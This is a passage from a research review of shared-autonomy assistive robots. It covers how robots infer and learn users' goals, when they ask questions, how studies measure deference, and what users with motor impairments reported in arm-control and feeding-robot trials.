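The detour is the same quantity that Dragan and Srinivasa used, the extra cost of her path compared with the best path to that goal. Dividing the time by the detour means that a long path can include more small errors than a short one. The robot's share of control then depends on its confidence in the most likely goal:

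α = max(0, 1 − 1/confidence)

Suppose the list contains the mug and the bottle, and she has steered for 20 time steps in two dimensions:

| She is steering towards | Detour for the mug | Detour for the bottle | Belief in the mug | Confidence in the mug | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mug | 5 | 50 | Over 99.9% | 4 | 0.75 |
| A napkin, which isn't listed | 40 | 50 | Over 99.9% | 0.5 | 0 |

The belief is almost the same in both rows, because the mug explains her path much better than the bottle does. Only the confidence shows that the mug explains her path badly in the second row. If the confidence in every goal is below a threshold, the robot concludes that her goal is missing from its list.

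The same thing happened when the researchers simulated an ideal path to an unlisted goal. The belief in one of the two listed goals soon approached 100%, so a robot that set its share of control by that belief would have taken over completely. But the confidence in both listed goals stayed low enough to leave the user in full control.

The test shares two weaknesses with earlier methods. It can't detect that she wants a napkin directly behind the mug until she steers past the mug, and it can't tell a missing goal from a tremor. A robot that mistook a tremor for a missing goal would give her the least help when steering is hardest for her, and might ask her to teach it a goal it already knows.

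### Teaching the robot a new goal

Once the robot has detected a missing goal, it asks the user for demonstrations. She steers without assistance, so the recordings show only her own movements. The robot then uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a way of scoring paths that would explain her behaviour. A neural network gives each path a score, and the robot plans paths that score highly. It adjusts the network so that her demonstrations score higher and its own paths score lower, then plans again. As this repeats, its highest-scoring paths should come to resemble hers.

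The robot adds the result to its original list of goals. Because it represents every goal as a cost function, the new goal can be either a place to reach or a skill such as pouring.

Eleven people, most with technical backgrounds, tried the method with a simulated arm that they steered by keyboard. They moved it to a goal the robot knew, moved it to one it didn't, and poured from a cup at an unknown place. They compared the method with direct teleoperation and with distance-based blending, and gave five demonstrations of each new task:

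| | Compared with blending | Compared with direct teleoperation |
|---|---|---|
| Known goal | About as good | Less effort and error |
| New tasks, before learning | Less effort (p = 0.0005) and error (p = 0.005) | About the same |
| New tasks, after learning | Higher ratings | Less effort, with smoother motion when pouring |

On the new tasks, blending pulled people towards a goal the robot already knew, and they had to work against it. In the pouring task, blending scored well for smooth motion, apparently because the motion was smooth even though it led to the wrong place. Before the new method had learned these tasks, it avoided interfering by giving control back, but participants didn't regard this as help and rated it as poorly as the other methods.

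The robot added only two goals, so the study can't show how well the method works with a list that has grown for months. Five unassisted demonstrations also take a lot of effort for someone who steers with two axes and several control modes. If each takes two minutes and later assistance saves 30 seconds per attempt, she needs 20 more attempts to recover the time. The demonstrations are therefore worthwhile for a door she opens every day, but not for a jar she opens twice a year.

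### Learning from ordinary use

A robot can avoid separate teaching sessions by treating each use as a demonstration. Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022), in *SARI*, start from the observation that people repeat the tasks that matter to them, such as opening the fridge. For the first few times, the user guides the arm through the whole movement. After that, the robot does three things each time she starts to steer:

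1. It compresses her inputs and the arm's positions so far into a short numerical code for the task she seems to be doing.
2. It proposes the motion she made in similar situations before, using a policy that it trained to imitate her.
3. It checks how closely the current interaction resembles the earlier ones. If the resemblance is strong, α rises. If she is doing something new, α falls and she gets control back.

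The last step uses a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar behaviour. It replaces the confidence formula, so the robot needs neither a list of goals nor a formula for scoring each path. The robot can't simply replay a recording, because the arm may start from a different place each time.

The robot also learns how this user likes to do the task. One person may move straight to a cup while another takes a longer route to avoid obstacles, and the robot imitates the route it has seen. It therefore defers to the user's way of reaching her goal, which many of the earlier methods ignored, as well as to the goal itself. But it may also copy a clumsy route that she took only because the joystick made a better one difficult.

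Jonnavittula and colleagues prove that, even in the worst case, the arm ends up within a fixed distance of the user's goal and stays there. That distance depends on how much her inputs vary and how similar the current task is to those the robot has learned. The guarantee is presumably weaker for someone with a tremor.

Later work extended the method from *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* and tested it in three user studies. The extended method matched existing approaches on tasks they had been given in advance and outperformed them on new ones. The first two studies involved non-disabled people. The third was a pilot with one disabled person who regularly operates wheelchair-mounted arms. This makes the pilot unusually relevant, but one participant is too few to generalise from.

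Familiar tasks could cause more errors as the robot learns more of them, because new tasks will probably begin like old ones more often. If the woman reaches towards the fridge to take a note off its door, her first inputs look just like the start of opening it. The robot may take over until her steering differs enough for the discriminator to detect.

### Learning someone's daily habits

Over several days, a robot can also learn when its user tends to want things. *COOPERA* (Ma, Lu et al., 2025) studies this in a simulated household. A large language model plays the user, based on a written profile of her habits and scores for five personality traits. Every hour from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., she chooses an intention, such as setting the dinner table, and divides it into three or five tasks. The robot watches a video of the first task and must infer what help she wants with the rest. Nobody gives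 the robot a command, so it can defer only to her goal.

In the evening, the simulated person marks each of the robot's suggestions as helpful or not and explains why. The robot uses this feedback to revise its profile of her and to retrain two classifiers, one for her intentions and one for her tasks. The robot did better than alternatives that relied on a record of past days or learned only what she tends to do at each hour.

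Ma and colleagues scored the robot from 0 to 1. A high score requires it to offer most of the help the person wants and little that she doesn't. A score of 0.5 could mean that she wants half of what it offers and that it offers half of what she wants. On the last day, the average scores were:

| Setting | Length | Score on the last day |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, same home | 5 days | 0.505 |
| Same person, a new home each day | 5 days | 0.465 |
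| Three people in turn, same home | 9 days | 0.439 |
| Three people in turn, three homes | 9 days | 0.344 |

The clearest evidence of improvement comes from comparing robots with and without experience. In an unfamiliar home, a robot that had already worked with the same person in four other homes scored 0.465, compared with 0.269 without that experience. With an unfamiliar person, experience with three other people raised the score less, from 0.258 to 0.343. Much of what the robot learned was therefore specific to one person, so a wheelchair arm passed to a new user would have to relearn a lot.

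The robot did worse around midday than in the morning and evening. Ma and colleagues attribute this partly to routine, since people's mornings and evenings are more predictable. So a rise in corrections at noon might mean only that the user is doing something less habitual, not that the robot has become worse at helping her.

Even with the best-scoring robot, a real user would have plenty to correct, and giving feedback every evening would add to the work. If the robot made four suggestions an hour, she would have to judge 48 every evening and give a reason for each. The simulation doesn't account for a user getting tired of this.

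Ma and colleagues checked their results against real people in two ways. In the first, six participants recorded their intentions for five days, and a language model turned these into tasks for the simulated household. In the second, six people took the simulated person's place in short sessions and typed their choices. The scores in both checks were close to those in the table. But participants in the short sessions mostly recalled their typical routines, which are more regular than real days. Nobody in either check lived with the robot.

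### When should the robot ask?

The robot in COOPERA has to act on its best guess. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of simulated household but lets the robot ask first. Each hour it can ask what the person is trying to do, and then which task or object she needs help with. It acts without asking if it chooses to or has used up its questions for the day.

They measure the value of asking with a single number:

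clarification utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

A robot that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores 0.6. If it asks at a quarter of the steps, its accuracy has to exceed 75% for it to score higher, and if it asks at half of them, 90%. Asking at every step could never raise its score, because its accuracy would have to exceed 120%.

He and colleagues compared eight ways for a robot to decide when to ask questions. Robots that asked generally inferred the person's needs better than robots that never did, especially on harder tasks. But asking more didn't reliably improve the help. A language model that decided from a plain prompt asked often without a matching gain in accuracy. Another, whose prompt included two worked examples, was highly accurate but asked the most. Two methods that learned from experience when to ask were also accurate but asked less, often asking a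 lot at first and then relying more on what they had learned.

Part of this result follows from the measure, which applies the same penalty to every question. If questions barely burdened the user, the robot that asked most might be the best. A robot can also score well by asking little. For example, one cautious method had high utility on several later days, although its average accuracy was lower.

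A cost comparison shows when a question is worth the interruption. One of the two learned methods uses the rule

ask if the chance of an error > cost of asking / cost of an error

Suppose answering a question takes the woman 4 seconds, and sending back the wrong object takes her 40. The robot should then ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10%. In the earlier mug example, where each push multiplied the odds by 1.5, the robot would ask if it had to choose after five pushes (12% chance of error) but act after six (8%).

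Now suppose the arm fetches her a drink every morning for 30 days. It has a 40% chance of picking the wrong one on each of the first five mornings, and a 5% chance after that:

| Robot | First 5 mornings | Next 25 mornings | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 5 × 16 s = 80 s | 25 × 2 s = 50 s | 130 s |
| Always asks | 5 × 4 s = 20 s | 25 × 4 s = 100 s | 120 s |
| Asks when the chance of an error is above 10% | 5 × 4 s = 20 s | 25 × 2 s = 50 s | 70 s |

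This assumes that the robot always understands her answer, as in the simulation, where an answer reveals the person's true intention or task. If it misunderstood 5% of answers, a question would take 4 + 0.05 × 40 = 6 seconds on average, and the threshold for asking would rise to 15%. If a mistake would do more harm, the robot should ask even when the chance of error is smaller, as in the off-switch game.

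The other learned method uses reinforcement learning, with a reward that discourages questions more strongly. The robot receives 1 for acting correctly without asking and −1 for acting wrongly. If the penalty for a question is 0.2, the robot receives 0.8 for asking when it would otherwise have been wrong, but −0.2 for asking when it would have been right anyway. When each decision is considered separately, the robot maximizes its expected reward by asking only when its chance of error exceeds 40%. The threshold is this high because the robot gets no credit after an unnecessary question, even though she still gets the right drink. If it received 0.8 in that case too, the threshold would be 10%.

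COOPERA and PACT were both tested mainly with simulated people, so how real users would respond is largely untested. A real user may give a vague answer, change her mind afterward, or become so annoyed by the questions that she stops using the robot. Neither test involves a joystick or a motor impairment, or gives the person a way to stop the robot halfway through an action. The tests are therefore evidence of how well a robot can learn a person's goals, but not of whether it respects her authority to overrule it. Home deployments, which a later section covers, come closer to testing that.

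### When an old habit ends

The worry about dropped goals depends on how the robot weighs old days against new ones. Suppose the arm starts toward a drink before the woman touches the joystick. It predicts her choice by counting the mornings she has chosen each drink, starting with one imaginary morning for each. After 30 mornings of coffee, it gives coffee odds of 31 to 1 over water. Then she switches to water for good, and sends the coffee back each time the arm brings it.

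One correction changes the odds only to 31 to 2, so the arm brings coffee again the next day. If it never asks, it keeps making this mistake for about a month. If it asks whenever its estimated chance of error is above 10%, it brings the wrong drink three times before it starts asking. After 300 mornings of coffee, though, it would bring the wrong drink 33 times before asking.

Forgetting helps here, as it did within a single reach. If each past morning loses 10% of its weight every day, a single correction is enough to make the robot ask the next morning, whether she drank coffee for one month or ten:

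| Robot | Wrong drinks after 30 coffee mornings | Wrong drinks after 300 coffee mornings |
|---|---|---|
| Counts all mornings equally, never asks | About 31 | About 301 |
| Counts all mornings equally, asks above 10% | 3 | 33 |
| Forgets 10% a day, asks above 10% | 1 | 1 |

But a robot that forgets too fast never becomes sure enough to stop asking. If the weight the arm gave to each morning's choice fell by 20% a day, it could never become more than about 86% sure of her choice, however regular she was, and would ask every morning.

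On these numbers, the robot can still adapt when her habits change even if she rarely corrects it, as long as each new correction still has a large effect. Neither COOPERA nor PACT tests this, because each simulated person keeps the same profile throughout.

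## How is deference measured in assistive tasks?

Researchers can't tell from a count of corrections alone whether a robot defers to its user, so they need other measures. The choice of measures depends on whether they define deference as following her commands, serving her goal or accepting her authority to overrule the robot. Questionnaires can also measure how much control she feels she has.

| Tracks | Measure | Definition | Status |
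|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Arbitration weight (α) | Robot's share of the executed motion | Established, usually as a setting |
| Command | Disagreement angle | Angle between the commanded and the executed motion | Proposed |
| Command | Share of orders followed | Orders carried out ÷ orders given | Mostly theory and simulation |
| Goal | Goal accuracy | Share of the time that the robot's most likely goal is the user's | Established |
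| Goal | Success at the stated goal | Attempts that reach the goal she named ÷ all attempts | Established |
| Goal | Time and input | Seconds, joystick movement and mode switches per task | Established |
| Authority | Overrides | Times she stops or redirects the robot per task | Established, but ambiguous |
| Authority | Time to compliance | Time from the start of her correction until the robot follows it | Proposed |
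| Authority | Effort to reverse | Input she needs before the robot abandons the wrong goal | Derived in theory |
| Experience | Sense of agency, trust, perceived control | Average rating on one or more statements | Established, but without a standard questionnaire |

"Established" means here that researchers have used the measure in studies with people, not that they agree on what it shows.

### Deference to the command

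The arbitration weight, α, is a setting the designer chose for the controller, not a measure of how the arm moved. If the woman and the robot both steer towards the mug at the same speed, the arm moves the same way whatever α is.

Some controllers, such as hindsight optimisation, have no α, so Javdani and colleagues instead divided the size of the robot's assistance by the size of the user's input. This ratio depends on the user as well as the robot. If the robot keeps assisting at 4 cm per second while the user's input drops from 4 to 1 cm per second, the ratio rises from 1 to 4. In the feeding study, the ratio tended to fall during an attempt, because many people gave little input until the fork was in position and then steered it to the bite they wanted.

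The simplest measure of obedience is the share of orders the robot follows. If a user gives a robotic arm 20 spoken orders and it carries out 18, the share is 90%. Joystick commands are harder to count because the arm may read the stick 50 times a second and follow each reading only partly. A researcher would have to decide how closely the arm's movement must match a command for the command to count as followed.

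### The disagreement angle

Collier, Narayan and Admoni, who ran the dial study in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, avoid that decision by measuring how far the arm's direction differs from the commanded one:

disagreement angle = atan2(|executed × commanded|, executed · commanded)

Here × and · denote the cross and dot products of the two motions, and the function atan2 turns them into an angle between 0 and 180 degrees.

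Suppose the woman pushes straight ahead, and the robot wants to move at the same speed but 60 degrees to the left. The formula then simplifies to

tan(disagreement angle) = α sin 60° / (1 − α + α cos 60°)

With α at 0.75, this is 0.65 / 0.625, or 1.04, which is the tangent of about 46 degrees. The other settings give:

| α | Disagreement angle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0° |
| 0.25 | 14° |
| 0.5 | 30° |
| 0.75 | 46° |
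| 1 | 60° |

Nothing in this calculation depends on what she wants. Suppose the bottle is straight ahead of the gripper and the mug is 60 degrees to the left:

| | She wants | She pushes towards | The robot heads for | Angle at α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her hand slips | Mug | Bottle | Mug | 46° |
| The robot guesses wrong | Bottle | Bottle | Mug | 46° |

The angle between the direction a user commands and the direction the robot moves can measure deference to the user's command, but not to her goal. If her hand slips, the robot may depart from her command to steer her toward the object she wants. If it guesses her goal wrong, it may depart by the same angle and steer her away from that object.

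The angle also doesn't measure speed. If the robot's command directly opposes the user's at equal speed and α is 0.25, the arm moves in the user's direction at half speed and the angle is 0. If α is 0.5, the arm stands still, and a motion of zero length has no direction. Many programming languages return 0 for atan2(0, 0), so a researcher could record a standstill as perfect agreement. Recording the arm's speed in the commanded direction would reveal both the slowdown and the standstill. The problem hardly arose for Collier and colleagues, because their joystick set the arm's speed and the robot influenced only its direction.

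### Deference to the goal

Goal accuracy is the share of an attempt during which the robot rates the user's real goal as the most likely one, so 14 seconds out of 20 is 70%. The study of visual and spoken feedback described earlier used this measure. It measures how well the robot infers the goal but not how the robot acts on that inference. For example, the users who told SAPS their goal aloud left it little to infer, but they still complained that it resisted them.

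Success at the stated goal is closer to what the user cares about, but researchers have to know the goal to measure it. Many experiments assign a goal, which makes success easy to check, but that goal may matter little to the participant. In the feeding study, Javdani and colleagues asked participants to say aloud which bite they wanted, and counted an attempt as successful only if the participant picked up that bite.

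They did not ask this when the robot was fully autonomous, because it chose the bite itself. Its success rate therefore measures how often it speared its target, while the other methods' rates measure how often people got the bite they had chosen. A robot that picked one of three bites at random and speared 90% of its targets would get the bite the user wanted only 30% of the time.

Other definitions of success can also fail to show whether a robot followed its user's goal. In *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), a virtual robot succeeded in all 100 of its solo runs once its controller ruled out collisions. A run counted as a success if the robot reached any goal on the map, so this result measures navigation rather than deference. When people steered the robot by keyboard, the researchers gave them a particular target and treated the other goals as distractors.

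Jeon and colleagues measured "goal error" as the distance from the robot's hand to the nearest goal. This works when the nearest goal is the one the user wants. But if a mug and a bottle are both possible goals, an arm that stops at the bottle has an error of zero even when the user wants the mug.

Time and joystick input measure how difficult it is for the user to reach her goal, provided that she reaches it, but they also depend on practice. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) compares direct control with shared autonomy on three tasks in a home, where the user steers a robot through muscle signals. Shared autonomy was faster on average in two of the tasks. It was slower where the user had practised the automatic alignment only once, and faster where the user had used it repeatedly. Researchers who stopped after one attempt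 could therefore mistake the time needed to learn the assistance for a failure of the assistance.

### Deference to the user's authority

To count overrides, a researcher first has to decide what counts as one. A press of the stop button is clear, but a brief push against the robot's motion may be a correction or a slip. The count also shows only how often the user tried to overrule the robot. Whether the robot gave way is a separate matter, which two further measures address:

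time to compliance = time when the arm starts to follow the correction − time when the correction began

effort to reverse = total input from the start of the correction until the robot's most likely goal changes

The effort measure follows from Aronson and Short's analysis of how past pushes accumulate. In the earlier example, after 50 pushes towards the bottle, a user needed 51 opposing pushes to reverse a robot that never forgot evidence, but only four if it forgot gradually. Aronson and Short left tests with users to later work. A researcher could run one by asking people to switch objects at a set point in the reach, much as Jeon and colleagues did with simulated users.

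Some people will fail to redirect the robot before time runs out, and excluding those attempts from the measurement would make the robot look more responsive than it is. When people steered the virtual robot in *Robot Trajectron V2*, assistance reduced collisions from 5.4% of attempts to none and raised the success rate from 94.6% to 97.3%. But 2.7% of the assisted attempts ended unfinished, compared with none under direct control. These figures don't show whether the robot resisted its users, but averaging completion time over only the successful attempts would exclude those in which resistance was most likely.

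A robot can do well on authority but badly on command if its user can stop it but not steer it. The arm that Collier and colleagues used moved only while the participant was moving the joystick. With α at 1, the participant had no control over the arm's direction but could stop it at once by letting go of the joystick.

### Sense of agency at five levels of assistance

Collier and colleagues used this arm to test how assistance affects people's sense of agency, the feeling of controlling what happens. Twenty-four participants steered it with a joystick, which moved it forwards and sideways when pushed and up and down when twisted. They didn't have to rotate the gripper or switch modes. The robot didn't have to infer which object they were meant to grasp, and it always steered in a straight line to a point in front of that object.

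Each participant grasped a small can in five pairs of attempts without knowing the value of α. The second attempt in each pair used 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, in random order, and the first differed from it by between 0 and 0.4. Participants said which attempt had more assistance, then rated four statements about the second one on a five-point scale:

- the arm moved as they wanted, as if it were obeying their will;
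- they felt they were controlling its movement;
- it did not move as they intended (scored in reverse);
- they felt they were causing the movement they saw.

The statements came from a virtual-reality study in which two people shared control of an avatar's arm.

More than half of participants noticed a difference in α of 0.2, but most missed a difference of 0.1. Ratings on all four statements fell as α rose. For every statement, the drops from 0.25 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.75 were significant, but the drops from 0 to 0.25 and from 0.75 to 1 were not.

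The disagreement angle changes in a similar way when the user and the robot disagree strongly. For example, if their directions are 120 degrees apart, the angle grows by 19 degrees between α = 0 and 0.25, by 41 degrees in each of the next two steps of 0.25, and by 19 degrees in the last. This fits the idea that people feel less agency when the arm departs from their command, but they may also just find neighbouring settings hard to tell apart at either end of the scale.

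Collier and colleagues also compared average agency with the length of the arm's path and found a correlation of 0.52, so people tended to feel more agency when the arm took a longer, less efficient path. But α probably accounts for much of this relationship, because lowering it gives the user more say and removes the robot's straight-line steering. A researcher would have to compare attempts at the same α to find out whether agency and efficiency conflict for any other reason. Collier and colleagues also treated 120 ratings from 24 people as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The trade-off isn't strict, since some attempts at high α had both a nearly straight path and an agency rating above neutral.

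The evidence for the disagreement angle is weaker. Larger angles tended to go with agency ratings below neutral, but Collier and colleagues report no correlation between the two. They base the angle on the comparator model, in which people lose some of their sense of agency when an action's result differs from what they expected. They suggest that the angle tracks the immediate feeling of agency rather than a person's considered judgement about it, but their survey measured considered judgements, which the angle may not be meant to track. Because the robot always had the right goal, the study didn't test whether people mind a large angle more when the robot is wrong.

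### What people did with the dial

The same participants then chose α themselves with a dial. The dial always started at 0.5, and they could turn it before or during a trial. They grasped a thin water bottle and a golf ball on a tee, each from two positions and twice per position, for 192 trials in all. The experimenters told them that speed didn't matter.

| Outcome | Share of the 192 trials |
|---|---|
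| Average α at or close to 0.5 | 53.6% |
| Average α around 1 | 20.3% |
| α at 0 | 4.7% |
| No change to α during the trial | 66.7% |
| A change large enough to notice | 15.6% |

These results could mean that most people like an equal split, or that most people leave a dial at its starting value. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting value may have biased the choices, and suspect that using the dial while steering took too much attention. Randomizing the starting value would help separate these explanations. If people stayed near their starting value whether it was 0.2 or 0.8, the average setting would be weak evidence of what they prefer.

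The trials near 1 are more informative because participants had to turn the dial to reach that setting. These trials were about four times as common as trials at 0, which is evidence that some people choose a lot of assistance even though it lowers their sense of agency, at least when the robot never aims at the wrong object.

The participants came from a university's recruitment pool rather than a sample of people who use assistive robots, and 58% were aged 18 to 24. Collier and colleagues warn that people with disabilities may experience agency differently. The task also differed from those that users of assistive robots face. Direct control is much harder for someone who has to switch modes on a two-axis joystick, so assistance might reduce her sense of agency less, or even increase it by letting her do something she couldn't do before. Collier and colleagues cite studies outside assistive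 robotics in which automation increased people's sense of agency.

### Different questionnaires for the same experience

The Collier result is hard to check against other studies because researchers measure agency in so many ways. The systematic review *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 studies published between 2011 and early 2024, chosen from 728 search results, including duplicates, across five databases. Some studied autonomy, mostly defined as the experience of acting willingly and in line with one's values, and others studied sense of agency, mostly defined as the feeling of control over one's actions and their consequences. Four defined neither term.

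Only two of the 22 studies Glawe and colleagues reviewed used the same established questionnaire. Four used a single question of their own. Three used interviews, but the researchers did not explain how they decided which remarks were about autonomy or agency. Glawe and colleagues judged the studies too different to combine in a meta-analysis. They found no clear trend in how any of the factors they reviewed, such as a robot's adaptiveness or human likeness, affects the experience of autonomy or agency.

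Five of the studies measured agency through intentional binding, people's tendency to judge the gap between an action and its result as shorter when they caused the result themselves. For example, if a tone follows a key press by 250 milliseconds, someone might judge the gap as 180 milliseconds when she presses the key herself, but as 240 when a machine simulates the press. The binding effect is the difference of 60 milliseconds.

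Even these five studies calculated it differently. Three asked people to estimate the gap, and two worked it out from where people thought a clock hand had been. Two used the raw estimate, while the others subtracted a baseline. With the raw estimate, which would be 180 in the example, a person who underestimates every short interval would seem to have a strong sense of agency.

Intentional binding suits a single key press better than a joystick, where the action and its result overlap for many seconds. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) also note in *Preserving Sense of Agency* that recent work has questioned whether indirect measures like this one predict how people experience a system. They asked 21 people to imagine using various household robots and to rate control, intention, predictability, free will, decision-making and responsibility.

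The four statements that Collier and colleagues used are mostly about movement, so they measure deference to the command. Decision-making and responsibility have more to do with the user's goals and authority. If the woman teaches the arm to fetch her mug every morning and it then does so by itself, she might disagree that she is controlling its movement but agree that the decision is hers. In the study by Yang and colleagues, people did expect more agency over a robot they had taught than over one its manufacturer had programmed, although both would act autonomously. Neither α nor the disagreement angle would measure that difference.

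Glawe and colleagues left out robots that need a human operator, so the review covers few robots like the wheelchair arm. But studies of shared autonomy have the same measurement problem. For example, Belsare and colleagues asked only one question each about perceived control, trust, helpfulness, frustration and whether the robot had recognised the objective.

Similar questions can also produce different results. In the feeding study by Javdani and colleagues, participants' agreement with "I felt in control" differed significantly between every pair of the four methods. Their agreement that the robot did what they wanted, or that it perceived their goals accurately, did not differ significantly between any pair. With 22 participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but asking about perceived control clearly isn't a substitute for asking about goals.

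Trust ratings are also hard to interpret because people don't always hold the robot responsible for its mistakes. Of the eight people who had a failed attempt with the fully autonomous robot, five commented on the algorithm's failure. Javdani and colleagues found that when people shared control with the robot, they did not blame the algorithm even for failures it had caused, such as poor alignment. Users may therefore still give a shared-autonomy robot high trust ratings partly because they can't tell which mistakes it caused.

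### What few overrides can mean

Some studies treat a lack of user input as a result in its own right. Brooks and Szafir (2020), in *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, defined "acceptance of assistance" as the share of a successful grasp during which the user gave no input. Their 27 participants wore augmented-reality headsets while steering a robot arm to four objects. Separate groups saw no display, a sphere around the object the robot had inferred, or the sphere and the robot's planned path:

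| Display | Time without input | Usability, out of 100 | Predictability, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 63 | 2.2 |
| Goal only | 39% | 65 | 2.3 |
| Goal and path | 58% | 77 | 3.2 |

When the goal and the path were shown, people spent significantly more time without giving input and rated the robot significantly more predictable than with no display. Usability did not differ significantly. The rise in predictability suggests that people gave less input because they accepted what the robot was doing, since people who had given up would have had little reason to find it easier to predict.

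*CoNav Chair* (2025), which tests a shared-control wheelchair, uses nearly the opposite measure. Its "control percentage" is based on the amount of joystick input, and a higher value counts as a greater burden. If someone steers for 30 seconds of a 50-second journey, her control percentage is roughly 60% and her acceptance is 40%. Less input improves the score on either measure, whether she steers less because she is satisfied or because she is exhausted.

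The effect of letting go also depends on the robot's controller. The arm in the Collier study stops when the user releases the joystick, whereas the legible arm in an earlier section takes over completely. Comparing user input between the two would therefore treat stopping the robot and giving it control as the same action.

Override counts have the same ambiguity. The number depends on how often the robot is wrong, how often the user notices, and how often she then does something about it:

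overrides = errors × share she notices × share of noticed errors she corrects + needless overrides

Suppose three robots each fetch 20 objects for the woman, and she overrides each robot twice, never needlessly:

| | Errors | Errors she notices | Errors she corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good assistance | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Resignation | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Unnoticed error | 10 | 2 | 2 |

The override count is the same for all three, and success at the stated goal distinguishes only the first from the others. If her corrections work, she gets the right object 20 times from the good robot and 12 times from each of the other two. To tell resignation from unnoticed error, the researcher also has to know what she noticed. One way is to pause some attempts and ask her which object the robot is heading for, as Liu and colleagues did in their simulation. If she knows it is heading for the wrong object and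 does nothing, she may be resigned or may not mind the error, so the researcher should also ask how much the error matters to her.

The number of pushes a user needs to change the robot's goal can suggest why she stopped correcting it. If she needs 51, giving up is reasonable because the robot hardly responds to her corrections. If she needs only four, the reason may be fatigue, an awkward input or an error too small to bother with. Ratings of perceived control can also help explain why she stopped, because they would probably be low for someone who has given up but could stay high for someone who hasn't noticed the errors.

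Farhadi and colleagues recommend a similar mixture of performance, error-correction patterns, and user reports for robots and other devices that people control through brain signals. For a wheelchair-mounted robotic arm, the minimum would be the user's stated goal, a log of her corrections and the robot's responses, and an occasional question about what she thinks the robot is doing. The question has to be occasional because it prompts her to watch the robot more closely, so she may notice errors she would otherwise have missed.

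## How much control do users of assistive robots want to keep?

Most participants in the studies described so far could have picked up the mug by hand. They may resent help that the woman with the robot arm on her wheelchair would welcome, or not mind a failure that would leave her without a drink. Studies of people with motor impairments are few and small, but they are the best guide to how much control she would want to keep.

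One of the earlier studies, by Kim and colleagues in 2012, examined how a robot's autonomy affects performance and satisfaction among people with spinal cord injuries. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, cite it to support the claim that users prefer to share control with a robot rather than give it all up. They then let users decide how much help to accept.

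### Letting users tune the assistance

Four men with spinal cord injuries and 13 uninjured people used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of two objects. In one task they grasped the object, and in another they scooped from it with a spoon. The arm blended their commands with its own plan, and its share of control, α, rose with its confidence about which object was the goal. Three settings determined how α rose: the confidence at which help began, the confidence at which α levelled off, and the highest α allowed.

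Participants tried the arm without help and at three preset levels, then asked for "more", "less" or "little more". An operator changed the settings to match, so participants never had to handle the numbers themselves. Suppose help starts at a confidence of 0.2 and levels off at 0.7, where α reaches 0.6. At a confidence of 0.45, α is 0.3. A request for "more" lowers both confidence settings by 0.1 and raises the maximum α by 0.1, so α at the same confidence becomes 0.49. If the user then asks for "less", the step size halves, which stops the settings from swinging back and forth. Tuning took 10 minutes on average and never more than 15.

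Each person tuned the arm once for each task, starting the second round from the level they had chosen in the first. On average, the injured participants raised the assistance in the second round (p = 0.020), while the uninjured ones lowered it (p = 0.006) and performed worse as a result. Four people are too few to confirm this difference, but if it is real, studies of non-disabled people underestimate how much help someone like the woman would choose.

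Gopinath and colleagues also argue that people weren't only trying to finish quickly. In seven of the 34 rounds, the setting they chose was slower than the highest preset by at least one standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in an average. But each average came from only about three attempts, so chance alone would have produced roughly six to nine such rounds if the two settings had been equally fast. The uninjured participants' decision to give up useful help is stronger evidence.

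The injured participants were significantly slower than the uninjured ones at the highest preset (p = 0.027), but not with their own settings (p = 0.096). The paper calls the two groups statistically equivalent, but a study with four injured people could easily miss a real difference.

### Eating with a robot outside the laboratory

A feeding robot brings a fork to the user's face, so people may be more careful about what they let it do. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' laboratory study, *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), ten people with mobility impairments each ate 15 bites. According to *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026), the participants did not uniformly prefer a more autonomous robot, and their preferences depended on comfort, predictability and how well the robot's behaviour suited the situation.

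*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon et al., 2025) describes a feeding robot tested outside the laboratory. The user opens a web page on her phone or tablet and taps a piece of food in a live picture of the plate. The robot shows her up to three possible outlines of the piece, and she picks one. The arm spears the food, then waits for her command to move to her mouth and moves away when she says she has finished. She can pause it, send it back or make it retry at any point. The robot defers to her on which bite to take and when, but plans the movements itself.

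Five people aged 42 to 62 ate a meal of their choice this way in an office or conference room. Four had spinal cord injuries, and one had arthrogryposis, a condition that stiffens the joints. A sixth person ate in a cafeteria. He has quadriplegia, helped design the system as a "community researcher", and is an author of the paper. All six need caregivers' help to eat, though two sometimes feed themselves.

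| Participant | Input | Median time per bite | Attempts that picked up food | Problems the user solved | Researcher interventions | Usability grade (C is average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voice | 2 min 26 s | 79% | 8 | 1 | D |
| 2 | Stylus | 1 min 10 s | 65% | 2 | 10 | C |
| 3 | Stylus | 1 min 0 s | 69% | 7 | 7 | F |
| 4 | Touch | 1 min 10 s | 88% | 22 | 3 | A+ |
| 5 | Touch | 1 min 15 s | 79% | 5 | 1 | B+ |
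| Community researcher | Mouth joystick | 1 min 41 s | 78% | 3 | 2 | A |

Apart from missed bites, users solved 47 problems through the app, and researchers stepped in 24 times to move the plate, straighten the fork or restart software. The users' total makes the robot look better than it was, because participant 4 solved 22 of those problems, most of which were pop-ups on his own phone. Without him, users solved 25 problems and researchers stepped in 21 times.

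Every participant rated the robot at least as highly as a caregiver for giving them a sense of independence and letting them decide what to eat next. All but one of the six agreed that they felt confident they would stay safe. But four of the five participants named speed as the first thing to improve (people without disabilities take 18 to 30 seconds per bite). The remaining participant, who gave the robot an F, already feeds himself some of the time with a 3D-printed fork holder. He thought the robot would help people who couldn't use a tool like his.

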